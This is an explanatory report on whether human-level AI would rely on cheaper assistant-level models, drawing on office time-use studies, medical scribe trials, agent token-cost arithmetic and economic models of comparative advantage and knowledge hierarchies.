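# Would human-level AI still rely on assistant-level AI? How work is divided between stronger and weaker systems

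## What the question asks, and what it takes for granted

Highly trained people seldom work without support. Judges have clerks, litigators have paralegals, and professors have research assistants. These professionals could do the delegated work themselves, but someone with less training can do it for less money. AI developers have begun to build similar systems, in which a capable, expensive model plans a job and passes parts of it to cheaper models. It is an open question whether this arrangement will last once AI systems overcome their present shortcomings. An AI system as capable as a trained professional might still rely on weaker systems, or it might do the whole job itself, running several copies of itself if necessary.

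In this report, *human-level AI* means an AI system that can do most of the work people do for pay, about as well as a trained person. *Assistant-level AI* means a cheaper, weaker or narrower system that does routine parts of a job under direction but could not reliably do the whole job. Whether a system counts as assistant-level therefore depends on the job. For example, a system that can only assist a patent attorney may be able to run a reception desk alone.

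### The employment test and the habile system

The definition of human-level AI follows a proposal by Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the field's early leaders. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Nilsson recalls suggesting an "employment test" in 2005. To pass it, programs must be able to do every kind of job that people are ordinarily paid to do, from unskilled labour to management. Researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, notes that Nilsson softened the test by requiring only that machines be able to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone uses them to do so, since many present jobs will vanish anyway. MIRI also doubts that any single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. The test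 therefore compares a machine with a whole workforce rather than with one professional.

The sample jobs on one of Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist and meeting planner, along with financial examiner and computer programmer. A system that passed the test in full could do both the support jobs and the jobs they support, so if it used assistants, it would be for some reason other than lacking their skills.

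Researchers have recently moved from measuring whole jobs to measuring the tasks inside them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), at MIT, gathered more than 17,000 workers' evaluations of how AI handles over 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Tasks are the better unit for a question about the division of labour, because professionals and their staff divide the work inside a job.

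Nilsson gave a kind of answer to the question ten years before the employment test. AI research had by then turned from general problem-solvers to specialised "performance programs", each competent in one narrow area. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) expected a turn back towards general programs and predicted that these would use the specialised ones as tools, "much like humans do". Nilsson called such a general program a "habile" system, meaning that it could learn to use smart tools as people do. In a passage from the 2005 article, quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), Nilsson argues against trying to automate all jobs by building one special-purpose system after another, and for a general system that people can teach. This is consistent with the earlier prediction, because Nilsson rejects specialised programs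 only as a route to human-level AI, which could still use them as tools.

But an assistant is somewhat different from a tool. A scheduling program takes input in a fixed form, returns an answer, and costs almost nothing to run. Hardly anyone would dispute that a human-level AI would use one, just as an accountant uses a spreadsheet. An assistant takes instructions in ordinary language, exercises some judgment, and makes mistakes that somebody else has to catch. Nilsson's habile systems are a strong reason to think a human-level AI would use tools, but they leave open whether it would use assistants.

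### The argument from human staff

The thought that human-level AI would want assistants usually rests on the analogy with human staff. Four premises carry it:

1. The expert's time is scarce.
2. Much of the expert's job is routine.
3. The expert can separate the routine part from the rest cheaply, without spending as long on explaining and checking as on doing the work.
4. Someone cheaper can do the routine part well enough.

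The argument depends on all four premises. If explaining a task takes longer than doing it, for instance, it doesn't matter how cheap the assistant is. Whether each premise holds is an empirical question even in a human office, and an AI system differs from a human expert in at least three ways that bear on the premises.

A trained model can be copied, so a company that needs a second instance can start one as soon as it has computers free, and the copy has every skill of the original. A hospital that needs a second surgeon waits years for one. Copies are still limited, since each uses computing power that somebody pays for. The case for dividing work between a strong model and a weak one therefore rests on the difference in their running costs rather than on a shortage of expert hours.

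A model also doesn't tire of dull work. Law firms keep partners away from document filing partly because partners would do it badly after a few hours, or quit. A model that starts afresh on each invoice handles the thousandth the same way as the first, so this reason for delegating, which has little to do with wages, doesn't apply.

Finally, users can tell a model to think less. Many models now have an *effort setting*, which controls how much they reason before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max. The "someone cheaper" in the argument may then be the expert itself, on a low setting. But according to OpenAI's rate card for business customers, more effort can change how much text a model uses but not its price per unit of text. A strong model on low effort is still billed at its own high rate for everything it reads, so the effort setting is a poor substitute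 for a cheaper model on work that is mostly reading.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Saying that human-level AI would "rely on" assistants can mean that it could not do the job without them, that it would finish the job more cheaply or quickly with them, or that the result would be better. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another.

The claim of necessity is the easiest to refute. If a strong system finishes a job alone, at whatever cost, then it didn't need a weaker system for that job. Testing the claim of economy means comparing the total cost of delegating with that of the cheapest sensible way to run the strong system alone, which may be on a lower effort setting. The cost of delegating must include *overhead*, which is the cost of writing the instructions, reading and checking what comes back, and redoing work that failed.

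The claim that weaker helpers lead to better work can mislead in a different way. If a strong system produces better results with weaker helpers than alone, but does equally well with copies of itself as helpers, then the improvement came from dividing the work. The helpers' weakness contributed nothing except perhaps a lower price. An experiment needs the comparison with copies to separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of using weaker helpers.

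### How an agent works and how it runs up a bill

For example, a company might want a memo comparing the warranty terms of forty suppliers, each with a web page on the subject, and give the job to a language model. The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the company pays by the token. *Pricing*, the price list for Anthropic's Claude models, puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, so the forty pages come to about 100,000.

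The model by itself only turns text into text. When the model outputs a request for a page, the software around it, the *harness*, fetches the page and adds it to the model's *context*, which is all the text the model receives at that step. This repeats, page by page, until the memo is done. A model that uses tools and reads the results in a loop like this is an *agent*.

The company could also let the agent responsible for the whole task, the *lead*, divide up the work. The lead writes a *brief* for one part of the task ("find the length of the warranty and the exclusions on these ten pages, and return a table"). The harness then starts a *worker*, a second agent with an empty context, which does that part and sends back a report. *Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026) describes a harness of this kind, in which each brief gives the objective, the relevant files, the constraints and the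 criteria for accepting the work. The worker stops when it finishes or reaches its step limit. A worker may run on the same model as the lead or on a cheaper, weaker one, and it is an assistant in the sense defined above only in the second case.

Length is what makes such a job expensive. The model retains nothing between steps except its context, so at each step it has to process the whole context again. After the first page it processes 2,500 tokens, after the second 5,000, and after the fortieth 100,000. For *n* pages of *p* tokens each, the total is

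*p* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2,

which for the forty pages is 2,050,000 tokens, more than twenty times what the pages contain. GPT-6.1 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, costs $2 per million tokens of input. Reading every page once would cost 20 cents at that rate, and reading them in this cumulative way costs $4.10, leaving aside the instructions and whatever the agent writes. Doubling the number of pages roughly quadruples the bill.

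*Prompt caching* removes most of this. The provider stores the results of processing the earlier context and reuses them at the next step, so only the new page needs full processing. Storing costs a little more than ordinary input, and reuse costs far less. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late November 2026, sets the rates for GPT-6.1 Sol at $2.50 per million tokens to store text for thirty minutes and $0.10 to reuse it. At those rates, the forty pages cost 25 cents to store and about 20 cents to reuse repeatedly, roughly 45 cents in total instead of $4.10. The stored text expires, so if a lead waits past the time limit for a slow worker, the provider charges for its whole context again, which adds to the overhead.

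With caching in place, splitting the forty pages equally among four workers on GPT-6.1 Sol would bring the cost of reading down to about 30 cents, because no context grows beyond ten pages. That saves a third of the cost without using a weaker model. One worker on GPT-6 Luna, a small model at a twentieth of Sol's input price, could read all forty pages for about 3 cents. This would save most of the remaining cost, but only if Luna's reading is good enough that the lead doesn't have to repeat it.

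### Prices and abilities at the end of 2026

*Frontier models* are the most capable models available at a given time. A *small model* costs a small fraction of what a frontier model costs to run, and can sometimes run on a single machine. The following prices, in dollars per million tokens, come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's price lists, with OpenAI's October rate card used for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna.

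| Model | Input | Output | Reused (cached) input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

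Fresh input costs eighty times as much on Fable 5.2 as on Haiku 5.5, while reused input costs only twenty times as much. The gap also narrows on long contexts, because Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. Small models are therefore cheapest, relative to large ones, on short tasks with plenty of new text and little rereading.

The price of a token is also a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. Arya and Jain ran GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna separately on 23 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark in which an agent works at a command line and passes if its result satisfies tests written in advance. Sol passed 54.3% of the tasks, at an average cost of $1.17 per task. Luna passed only 8.7%, so it is a fair example of assistant-level AI for this kind of job. It cost $0.39 per task, a third as much as Sol, although the list prices would suggest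 a twentieth. Luna must have used several times as many tokens, most of them on failed attempts.

The strongest models can already do long jobs on their own. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model, describes it working for days on loosely defined engineering problems and coordinating hundreds of workers, sometimes more than a thousand. Those workers may all be copies of the lead model, so their number doesn't show whether it relies on weaker assistants. The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects and is about as close as any current benchmark comes to Nilsson's idea. Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on it, up from 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. By that measure AI has not reached human level, but it is now close enough that experiments on current models are relevant to the question.

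They do not bear on all three claims equally. If a present model can finish a job without assistants, a more capable successor should be able to as well, so findings that assistants aren't necessary should still hold. Findings about cost go out of date more easily, because they depend on the gap between the lead and the worker, and both keep changing. So far, the stronger model on OpenAI's rate card has remained twenty times as expensive as the weaker one. GPT-5.6 Sol, at a promotional rate, costs $4 per million input tokens and GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20, while their GPT-6 successors cost $2 and $0.10.

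## How professionals and their support staff divide work

Offices are a good place to check the four premises because their costs are mostly salaries and their staff can record how they spend their hours. Peter Sassone, an economist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had staff at large US companies do this between 1985 and 1994. The first report was *Survey Finds Low Office Productivity Linked to Staffing Imbalances* (1992), and *Office Productivity* (1996) gives the full method and figures.

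### Sassone's time logs

The study covered 1,719 people at five companies, in 20 departments ranging from engineering and accounting to corporate banking. They filled in logs with a fixed list of tasks, which Sassone adapted to each organisation and usually to each grade of staff. He then classed each task by the lowest grade to which it could reasonably be delegated. Booking a meeting room, for instance, would count as administrative support even if a manager did it.

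By this measure, managers spent 30% of their time on management, 38% on work that professionals below them could have done, and 17% on technical or administrative support work. Senior professionals, such as experienced engineers and financial analysts, spent 42% of their time on work at their own level, 18% on work that junior professionals could have done, and 24% on support work. Administrative staff spent 82% of their time on administrative work. Sassone called this pattern the "law of diminishing specialization". His interviews suggested that it does not extend to the most senior executives, who have enough staff to delegate to.

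So the premise that much of an expert's job is routine holds up well in these offices. How much an office saves by delegating that routine work depends on salaries. Sassone's calculations used a yearly cost of $60,000 for a senior professional and $25,000 for an administrative worker. If five senior professionals each spend 8 hours of a 40-hour week on administrative work, together they do one full-time administrative job at a professional's salary. If an assistant takes over that work, four professionals can do the 160 weekly hours of professional work that five did before, and the yearly cost falls from $300,000 to $265,000, or by almost 12%.

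That example assumes that the assistant is as fast as the professional and needs no instructions. To relax both assumptions, let the assistant take *k* hours over something that would take the professional one hour, and let the professional spend *h* hours explaining and checking it. Delegating then saves money only if

25*k* + 60*h* < 60.

A professional can spend up to 35 minutes of overhead on each hour delegated to an equally fast assistant, or about 22 minutes if the assistant takes 50% longer. That is plenty of time for a day's filing. But for an email that takes two minutes to answer, the limit is 70 seconds even with the faster assistant, and few people could explain the reply and check it in that time.

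The gap between the two salaries is similar to the gap in cost per task between GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol in Arya and Jain's tests. Unlike the administrative worker, though, Luna usually couldn't do the job.

Sassone did the same calculation for a whole 91-person department typical of those in the study. He kept the weekly hours of each kind of work fixed, set a target for how each grade of staff should divide its time, and found the cheapest mix of staff that could do all the work. The targets are a simplified version of how time was divided in the most specialised quarter of the departments he observed.

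| Grade | Yearly cost per person | Actual number | Cheapest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | $75,000 | 11 | 6.0 |
| Senior professionals | $60,000 | 28 | 22.7 |
| Junior professionals | $45,000 | 16 | 15.4 |
| Technical support | $35,000 | 18 | 14.0 |
| Administrative support | $25,000 | 18 | 25.5 |
| Total payroll | | $4,305,000 | $3,631,000 |

The saving is 15.7% of payroll, or about $7,400 a year for each of the original employees. But the targets also cut everyone's non-productive time from an average of about 13% to 5%, a change that has little to do with how work is divided. If non-productive time doesn't change, the same shift in staff mix saves only about 8%. Sassone says the cut isn't necessary to the analysis. The method does work without it, but roughly half of the saving depends on it. The calculation also doesn't separately list the time professionals spend briefing assistants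 and checking their work.

### Why offices cut secretaries anyway

Many offices instead decided they could manage with fewer secretaries, because word processors let professionals type their own documents and email later let them handle their own correspondence. Sassone's sample had 325 administrative workers for 1,083 managers and professionals, or about one to three. His cheapest mix for the typical department has more than one to two. The Christian Science Monitor's *ARE MANAGERS MANAGING?* (1990) reported his early results, from 1,563 employees, and gave his two explanations for the low ratio: support staff lost their jobs in each downturn, and personal computers were replacing secretaries.

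The later paper adds reasons why a company might do this even if it loses money. Companies tend to control the number of employees rather than the payroll, so a department head who can hire one more person will choose a professional over a secretary, and one who has to cut somebody will let the secretary go. Having more professionals also brings a department head more prestige, and often more pay. Computers were expensive, so companies paid for them by cutting support staff, on the theory that the computers would take over the work.

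To show what happens next, Sassone built a small model of an office with 4 managers, 20 professionals and 12 support workers. Every hour of management or professional work creates two hours of support work, and whatever the support workers can't get through falls to everyone else. After non-productive time and 48 hours of management, the office has 1,200 hours a week left. If *P* is the hours of professional work, then

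*P* + 2(48 + *P*) = 1,200,

which gives *P* = 368. With only six support workers the right-hand side drops to 984 and *P* to 296. The company has saved 8% of its payroll and lost 20% of its professional work.

Giving only the professionals better equipment doesn't help much. If they work 25% faster and the support staff stays at 12, output rises by only 7%, because the extra professional work creates extra support work. A similar bottleneck could arise when a company upgrades only the lead in an AI system, although the company can usually start more AI workers within minutes.

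In the case that most resembles the arrival of the word processor, everyone does support work 25% faster and the company dismisses half the support staff. Professional work then falls by 5% and payroll by 8%. Sassone considers this a mistake, but by his own figures each hour of professional work now costs about 3% less, leaving aside the price of the computers. His argument is stronger when the comparison is with buying the same computers and keeping all 12 support workers. In the model, that gives 432 hours of professional work, 17% more than at the start, for the original payroll. As long as professionals are still doing some support work, hiring another support worker is always worthwhile in the model, however fast the computers are.

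Sassone's argument assumes that an hour of a secretary's time can replace an hour of a professional's, and this is its weakest point. A dictated letter takes two people, and the professional has to wait for the typed copy and correct it. On a word processor, the professional types the letter while composing it, so there may be nothing left to hand over. A professional may still log eight hours of support work a week, but if it comes in two-minute pieces, an assistant can't take it over efficiently. Professionals may also have chosen to keep some of the work. According to Sassone's interviews, they delegated the dreary support tasks and kept the more interesting ones.

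Sassone himself raises a more general objection. Economic theory assumes that companies find the cheapest mix of staff, so at least some of the 20 departments should already have made such a large saving, but none had. He answers that they had no way to measure the problem. A secretary's salary appears in the budget, but the hours that engineers spend on filing do not. This explanation is believable for the early 1990s, but it is harder to believe that companies have kept missing the same saving for decades.

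In *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization*, Newport still makes Sassone's case and adds that support staff give professionals more time for concentrated work. His figure for the saving, around $13,200 per employee in 2018 dollars, is the old estimate adjusted for inflation, and software has changed office work a great deal since the original logs. Companies were probably right to stop paying people to type short letters, but probably wrong to give professionals whole jobs, such as arranging travel, that a secretary could have done from a single instruction. We can't tell from the time logs how much of the 24% was each kind of work.

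### Human scribes in emergency departments

Trials avoid part of this problem because they measure how much work an expert finishes with and without an assistant, which already accounts for time lost to explaining and checking. *Impact of scribes on emergency medicine doctors’ productivity and patient throughput* (Walker, Ben-Meir and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in five Australian emergency departments. A scribe follows a doctor through the shift with a computer on wheels and writes up each consultation. The scribe also books beds, finds old records and gets specialists on the phone. The doctor edits the notes and signs them off.

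The trial randomly assigned 12 trained scribes to the shifts of 88 senior doctors. Doctors saw an average of 1.31 patients an hour over 589 shifts with a scribe, compared with 1.13 over about 3,300 shifts without one, a gain of 15.9%. The median patient stay in the department fell from 192 minutes to 173. The doctors had volunteered, knew what the trial was for and could choose which patients to see, any of which may have inflated the result. Few of them had worked with a scribe before, which may have had the opposite effect.

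The benefit of a scribe depended heavily on the doctor's job. Senior doctors at triage, who start tests and treatment soon after patients arrive, saw 2.80 patients an hour with a scribe and 2.27 without. In the fast-track area for less serious cases, doctors saw no more patients with a scribe than without. In a two-year randomised trial in US veterans' clinics, *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity*, scribes raised the number of visits per full-time post in cardiology and orthopaedics, but not the number of patients each doctor saw in a day.

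Walker and colleagues also worked out the costs for one hospital. A doctor cost $165 an hour and a scribe $20.51, plus about $5 to recover the cost of training. A 15% gain in the doctor's productivity was worth $24.75 an hour, slightly less than the scribe cost, even though the scribe cost less than a sixth as much as the doctor. The programme gained $26.15 an hour overall only because shorter stays freed treatment cubicles, which the analysis valued at $26.91 an hour. One reason the doctor's productivity gain didn't cover the scribe's cost is that the scribe was there for the whole shift, including the parts with little to write down. A worker in an AI system is cheaper in this respect, since it costs nothing when it isn't running.

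Junior doctors have as much paperwork as anyone, but the researchers left them out of the trial. Their pay was so close to the scribes' that having scribes do the paperwork was unlikely to save money.

### AI scribes

AI scribes now do part of the human scribe's job. They listen to the consultation and draft the note, which the doctor corrects and signs. This is assistant-level AI working for a human expert. AI scribes cost far less than human scribes, but the gains from using them have so far been smaller.

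Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or neither. Over two months, physicians with Nabla cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, while those with DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, which limits the time it could have saved them. Both also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so physicians still had to check the notes.

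A smaller randomised trial of 66 physicians and other practitioners, described in UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, found a benefit of similar size. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, with no loss in note quality.

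*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, is the largest comparison, an observational study of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic medical centres, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe between 2023 and 2025. Having a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time and about half an extra visit a week, an increase of 1.7%. The extra revenue was $167 a month per clinician. At four of the five centres, the clinicians with scribes had opted in, so they may have been the ones with the most to gain.

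UCSF researchers found a bigger effect among 1,565 physicians, with adopters billing for 5.8% more work than non-adopters. But these physicians were not randomised either, and a fuller note may support a higher bill for the same visit. A review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on time saved as low-certainty. Its pooled estimate is a small saving, but the margin of error includes an increase in time spent.

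A human scribe added 16% more patients, while an AI scribe added less than 2% more visits. The different settings may account for much of the gap. An emergency doctor who finishes early can see the next patient in the queue, but a clinic doctor with a fixed list of appointments can't do much with 16 minutes scattered over a day. Drafting the note is also only one of the human scribe's many tasks, which include chasing radiology and making follow-up appointments. The AI scribe leaves those other tasks to the doctor. An assistant's low price matters less when it takes over only a small part of the work.

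### Reasons for having staff other than wages

Clinicians seem to like AI scribes more than the time saved would explain. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a non-randomised study of 263 clinicians, found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings are unlikely to fully explain such changes. Support staff must be doing something for professionals besides saving them paid hours, and the analogy depends partly on whether an AI system would want the same thing.

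A doctor can't look at a patient while typing notes, so handing off the notes frees some of the doctor's attention. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers sat in on 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. With an AI scribe, clinicians spent 77% of the time in eye contact with the patient, up from 70%. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but the total time per patient hardly changed, so the hospital gained no extra appointments.

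An AI system conducting the same consultation by text or voice would already have the conversation in its context and could write the note from it without looking away from the person it is talking to. Its context is the closest equivalent to limited attention. A weaker model could keep that context short by taking over a long reading job, but so could a copy of the lead. The only other reason to use the weaker model is its lower price.

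**Interruptions.** Perlow (1999) describes jobs that combine individual thinking, which needs long uninterrupted stretches, and work with other people, which breaks up those stretches. A secretary who answers the simple calls and passes on the difficult ones protects that time. Economists study arrangements like this as knowledge hierarchies. Interruptions disrupt a model less, because its harness can hold new messages until the model finishes a step, and the model then resumes from exactly the same context. Something still has to read the messages and decide which are urgent. A small model is well suited to that, but again because of its price.

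**Licensing.** The law reserves some acts for people with a licence, so a hospital must employ doctors and can give only some of the work to other staff. These limits can cause problems. In the trial by Walker and colleagues, one scribe entered a follow-up appointment and believed it was booked, but the scribe's computer permissions had blocked the booking. Another scribe ordered an X-ray for the wrong patient, and scribes are not licensed to order X-rays at all.

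Companies may want similar limits inside an AI system, such as denying access to payments to any worker that reads web pages written by strangers. But they can restrict a copy of the lead model as easily as a small model. Where the law requires a licensed human to sign the result, a human-level AI would itself be in the assistant's position, whether or not it used assistants of its own.

**Training successors.** Half of the scribes in the Australian trial were medical students, and the other half were preparing to apply to medical school. The job was a way into the profession for them, so the hospital was also paying to help prepare future doctors. Scribes can also give doctors more time to teach existing trainees. In *Medical Scribes in an Orthopedic Sports Medicine Clinic Improve Productivity*, surgeons rated their agreement that they had enough time to teach at 4.1 out of 5 on days with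 a scribe and 2.0 on days without one. Emergency doctors in *Scribe Impacts on Provider Experience, Operations, and Teaching* said they spent most of the time they gained on patients and some on teaching.

This reason doesn't apply to AI. A small model doesn't become a large one by assisting one, and a company that wants another expert can start another copy. Developers may train later models on records of finished work, but those records can come from the strong model working alone.

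**Catching errors.** The Australian researchers collected 16 reports of safety incidents involving scribes, about one for every 300 consultations. In half of them, the scribe had helped to prevent a medical error. In one case, a distressed mother showed the doctor her child's uninjured arm. The doctor couldn't see the triage notes from the bedside, but the scribe had them on the screen and stopped the X-ray of the wrong arm. Another scribe noticed a porter taking the wrong patient to the scanner. Scribes also introduced mistakes, such as adding one patient's drugs to another's pile. Reporting was voluntary, and Walker and colleagues suspect that people were more willing to report errors they had caught. Nobody collected reports from shifts without scribes for comparison. Still, these cases show that scribes who knew less medicine than the doctors could help because they were looking at something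 else.

An AI lead could get some of this benefit from a copy of itself with a fresh context, which would see the result without the reasoning that led to it. But the copy had the same training, so it will probably share some of the lead's blind spots. A different model, even one that is weaker overall, might notice an error that every copy would miss. Here, unlike in the other cases, a weaker assistant might improve the work in a way copies could not. It would have to catch enough errors to make up for its false alarms, since the lead would have to investigate each one and costs more to run.

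## What economic models say about who should do what

In the office evidence, most of the reasons for keeping support staff were about price. Economists have modeled when it is worthwhile to divide work between people of unequal ability, and each model assumes that something is scarce, usually the expert's time. That assumption needs checking when the expert and the assistant are both AIs running on the same computers.

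### Comparative advantage

An expert can gain from an assistant who is worse at every part of the job. The economist Noah Smith repeats the usual example in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. An investor types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from investing.

A patent attorney and an assistant make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose each patent application needs one legal analysis and six forms.

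| | Attorney | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one analysis | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Time for one form | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Forms given up for each analysis | 6 | 30 |

Working separately for 40 hours a week, the attorney completes 20 applications and the assistant about three. If the assistant only files forms, together they complete 30 applications a week. The assistant files 120 forms, and the attorney does all 30 analyses and files the other 60 forms. The assistant is slower at both tasks, but in the time each of them takes to do one analysis, the assistant could file 30 forms and the attorney only six. The attorney therefore has a *comparative advantage* in analysis, and the assistant has one in forms.

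The attorney still does some of the routine work. Restrepo (2025) points out in *We Won't be Missed* that comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise completely. People often think it does, but that misreads David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist behind the idea. In Ricardo's example of two countries trading two goods, at least one country specialises, but if the other is much larger, it goes on producing both. Similarly, a human-level AI that gained from assistants could still do a good deal of routine work itself.

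### When the expert and the assistant share the same chips

The attorney's gain depends on having only 40 hours a week. If the firm can hire a second, equally good attorney, that attorney adds 20 applications a week, compared with the assistant's 10. Being relatively good at forms is then not enough to make the assistant the better hire, because the assistant must also earn less than half an attorney's salary.

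In Noahpinion, Smith argues that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better, provided there is a "producer-specific" limit, one that restricts AI but not people. Computing power could be such a limit. In his example, a given amount of it yields $1,000 of value when an AI doctor uses it for an hour's appointment and $2,000 when an AI engineer uses it instead. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200, but the human should still see the patient because that frees the computing power for engineering. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* also says that people are short of time, while AI is short of computing power.

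Two AI models compete for the same limited supply of machines. Suppose the attorney and the assistant are both models, with the speeds in the table, and a company has two machines for 40 hours each. If each model needs a whole machine, running the strong model on both produces 40 applications, while running the strong model on one and the weak model on the other produces only 30. The company does better without the weak model, even though the weak model still has a comparative advantage in forms.

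Now suppose the weak model needs only a fifth of a machine. A form then takes 4 minutes of machine time instead of 10, an application takes 84 minutes instead of 120, and the company completes 57 applications. The break-even point is half a machine, since the weak model takes twice as long over each form. An AI assistant therefore has to be more efficient than the expert, in absolute terms, at the tasks it takes over, measured in chip-time or money per acceptable result. Only acceptable results count, because a form that the patent office rejects saves no time or money.

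Comparative advantage has failed to protect a weaker producer before. Smith gives the example of horses, which were still relatively good at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived. Their numbers collapsed because people had better uses for the urban land and human care they required. A comment under *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to human workers, who would have a comparative advantage "only in theory" if the resources that keep them alive could produce more AI labour instead. Small AI models are easier to displace than human workers, because switching a machine to a large model takes minutes and nobody has a reason to object, while turning food and housing into computing power would be slow and governments would probably resist it.

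Restrepo works out what people would earn if AI could do all work and computing power kept growing. A worker's wage would approach, at most, the value of the computing power needed to replace that worker. By the same reasoning, the gain from using a small model is the large-model computing it saves minus the computing it uses itself.

The original argument doesn't apply in a data centre, where the same chips can run either a small model or a frontier model, but it does apply to a phone or an old laptop that can run only the small one. Even a slow assistant on such a device is useful if the electricity is cheap enough.

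### Knowledge hierarchies

The patent example also depends on everyone being able to tell an analysis from a form. In much professional work, nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone tries to solve it. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, shows that a hierarchy is a natural way to organise work when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. Production workers learn to handle the easiest or most common problems and pass the rest up to specialised problem-solvers.

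Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a two-layer version of this model. Each worker spends one unit of time on a problem and solves a share *z* of problems alone. When a worker gets stuck, the expert spends *h* units of time on the question, whether or not the expert knows the answer. One expert can therefore support

*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. If a question takes a fifth of a unit (*h* = 0.2), the expert can support 10 workers who solve half of their problems, or 50 workers who solve nine in ten.

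Better workers ask for help less often, so the expert can support a larger team, but the expert still handles five questions per unit of time, and those questions are harder. An expert who can solve 95% of all problems can answer 90% of the weaker workers' questions, which adds 4.5 solved problems per unit of time. With the better workers, the expert can answer only half of the questions, which adds 2.5. Both figures exceed the 0.95 problems the expert would solve working alone, but the expert contributes less as the workers approach the expert's own level.

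The whole gain in this model comes from *h* being less than one. One interpretation is that the worker has already done the time-consuming part, such as drafting the memo, and the expert only has to decide what it should say. An AI lead gets this benefit if the worker gives it a short, accurate account of where the worker is stuck. If the lead has to reread all the sources before answering, *h* is close to one and the benefit nearly disappears.

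### AI at the bottom and at the top of the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs then add AI to an economy of such hierarchies. All AI agents have the same knowledge, and there is more than enough computing power to pair them with every human. The effect depends on where the AI's knowledge falls within the range of human knowledge before AI arrives.

A "basic" AI has about as much knowledge as the workers did. Companies use it for the lowest-level work, and some human workers move up into problem-solving. The people who remain workers become less productive because the best problem-solvers now supervise AI. The paper cites some anecdotal support, including a 2022 survey of merger lawyers in which AI took over document review and junior lawyers moved to legal analysis and dealing with clients.

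An "advanced" AI knows as much as the problem-solvers did. Companies use it to answer questions and possibly to do routine work, and some human problem-solvers go back to routine work. The least knowledgeable people gain because expert help becomes cheap. The most knowledgeable gain under either kind of AI because it gives them cheap workers to supervise, but they lose if the AI can solve every problem, because it then passes none up to them.

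Total output is lower if the AI can only give advice than if it can also work by itself. The least knowledgeable people do best with an AI that only advises, since it helps them without competing for their jobs.

These results are about human wages, but parts of the argument are also relevant to AI assistants. No company in the model uses AI in both layers, because the AI at the top can solve exactly the same problems as the AI at the bottom. In the model, an AI therefore gains nothing by asking a copy of itself for help, but the model leaves out the benefit of a fresh context.

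Ide and Talamàs include only one AI in their model because, when several AI systems need similar amounts of computing power, companies use only the most capable. Companies use weaker systems only if they need substantially less computing power, and the paper gives GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, two small models from 2024, as examples. The same reasoning doesn't apply to people, because each person has only their own time and a novice's time can't be turned into an expert's.

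A short calculation shows how much less computing the weaker system must use. Let one attempt by the strong model cost 1, one attempt by the weak model cost *c*, and each question to the strong model cost *h*. Assume that the strong model can solve everything the weak one can. Trying the weak model first then gives the same results as using the strong model throughout, and costs less if

*c* + *h*(1 − *z*) < 1.

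If both models cost the same (*c* = 1), the condition never holds. If the strong model has to start again on every problem passed up to it (*h* = 1), the condition becomes *c* < *z*. A weak model that solves 30% of problems must then cost less than 30% as much as the strong one.

This calculation, like the hierarchy model, assumes that a worker knows when it has failed. A language model can give a wrong answer confidently, so someone has to check its answers. The report later discusses small models that do pass hard questions to stronger ones.

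### Assistants with different strengths

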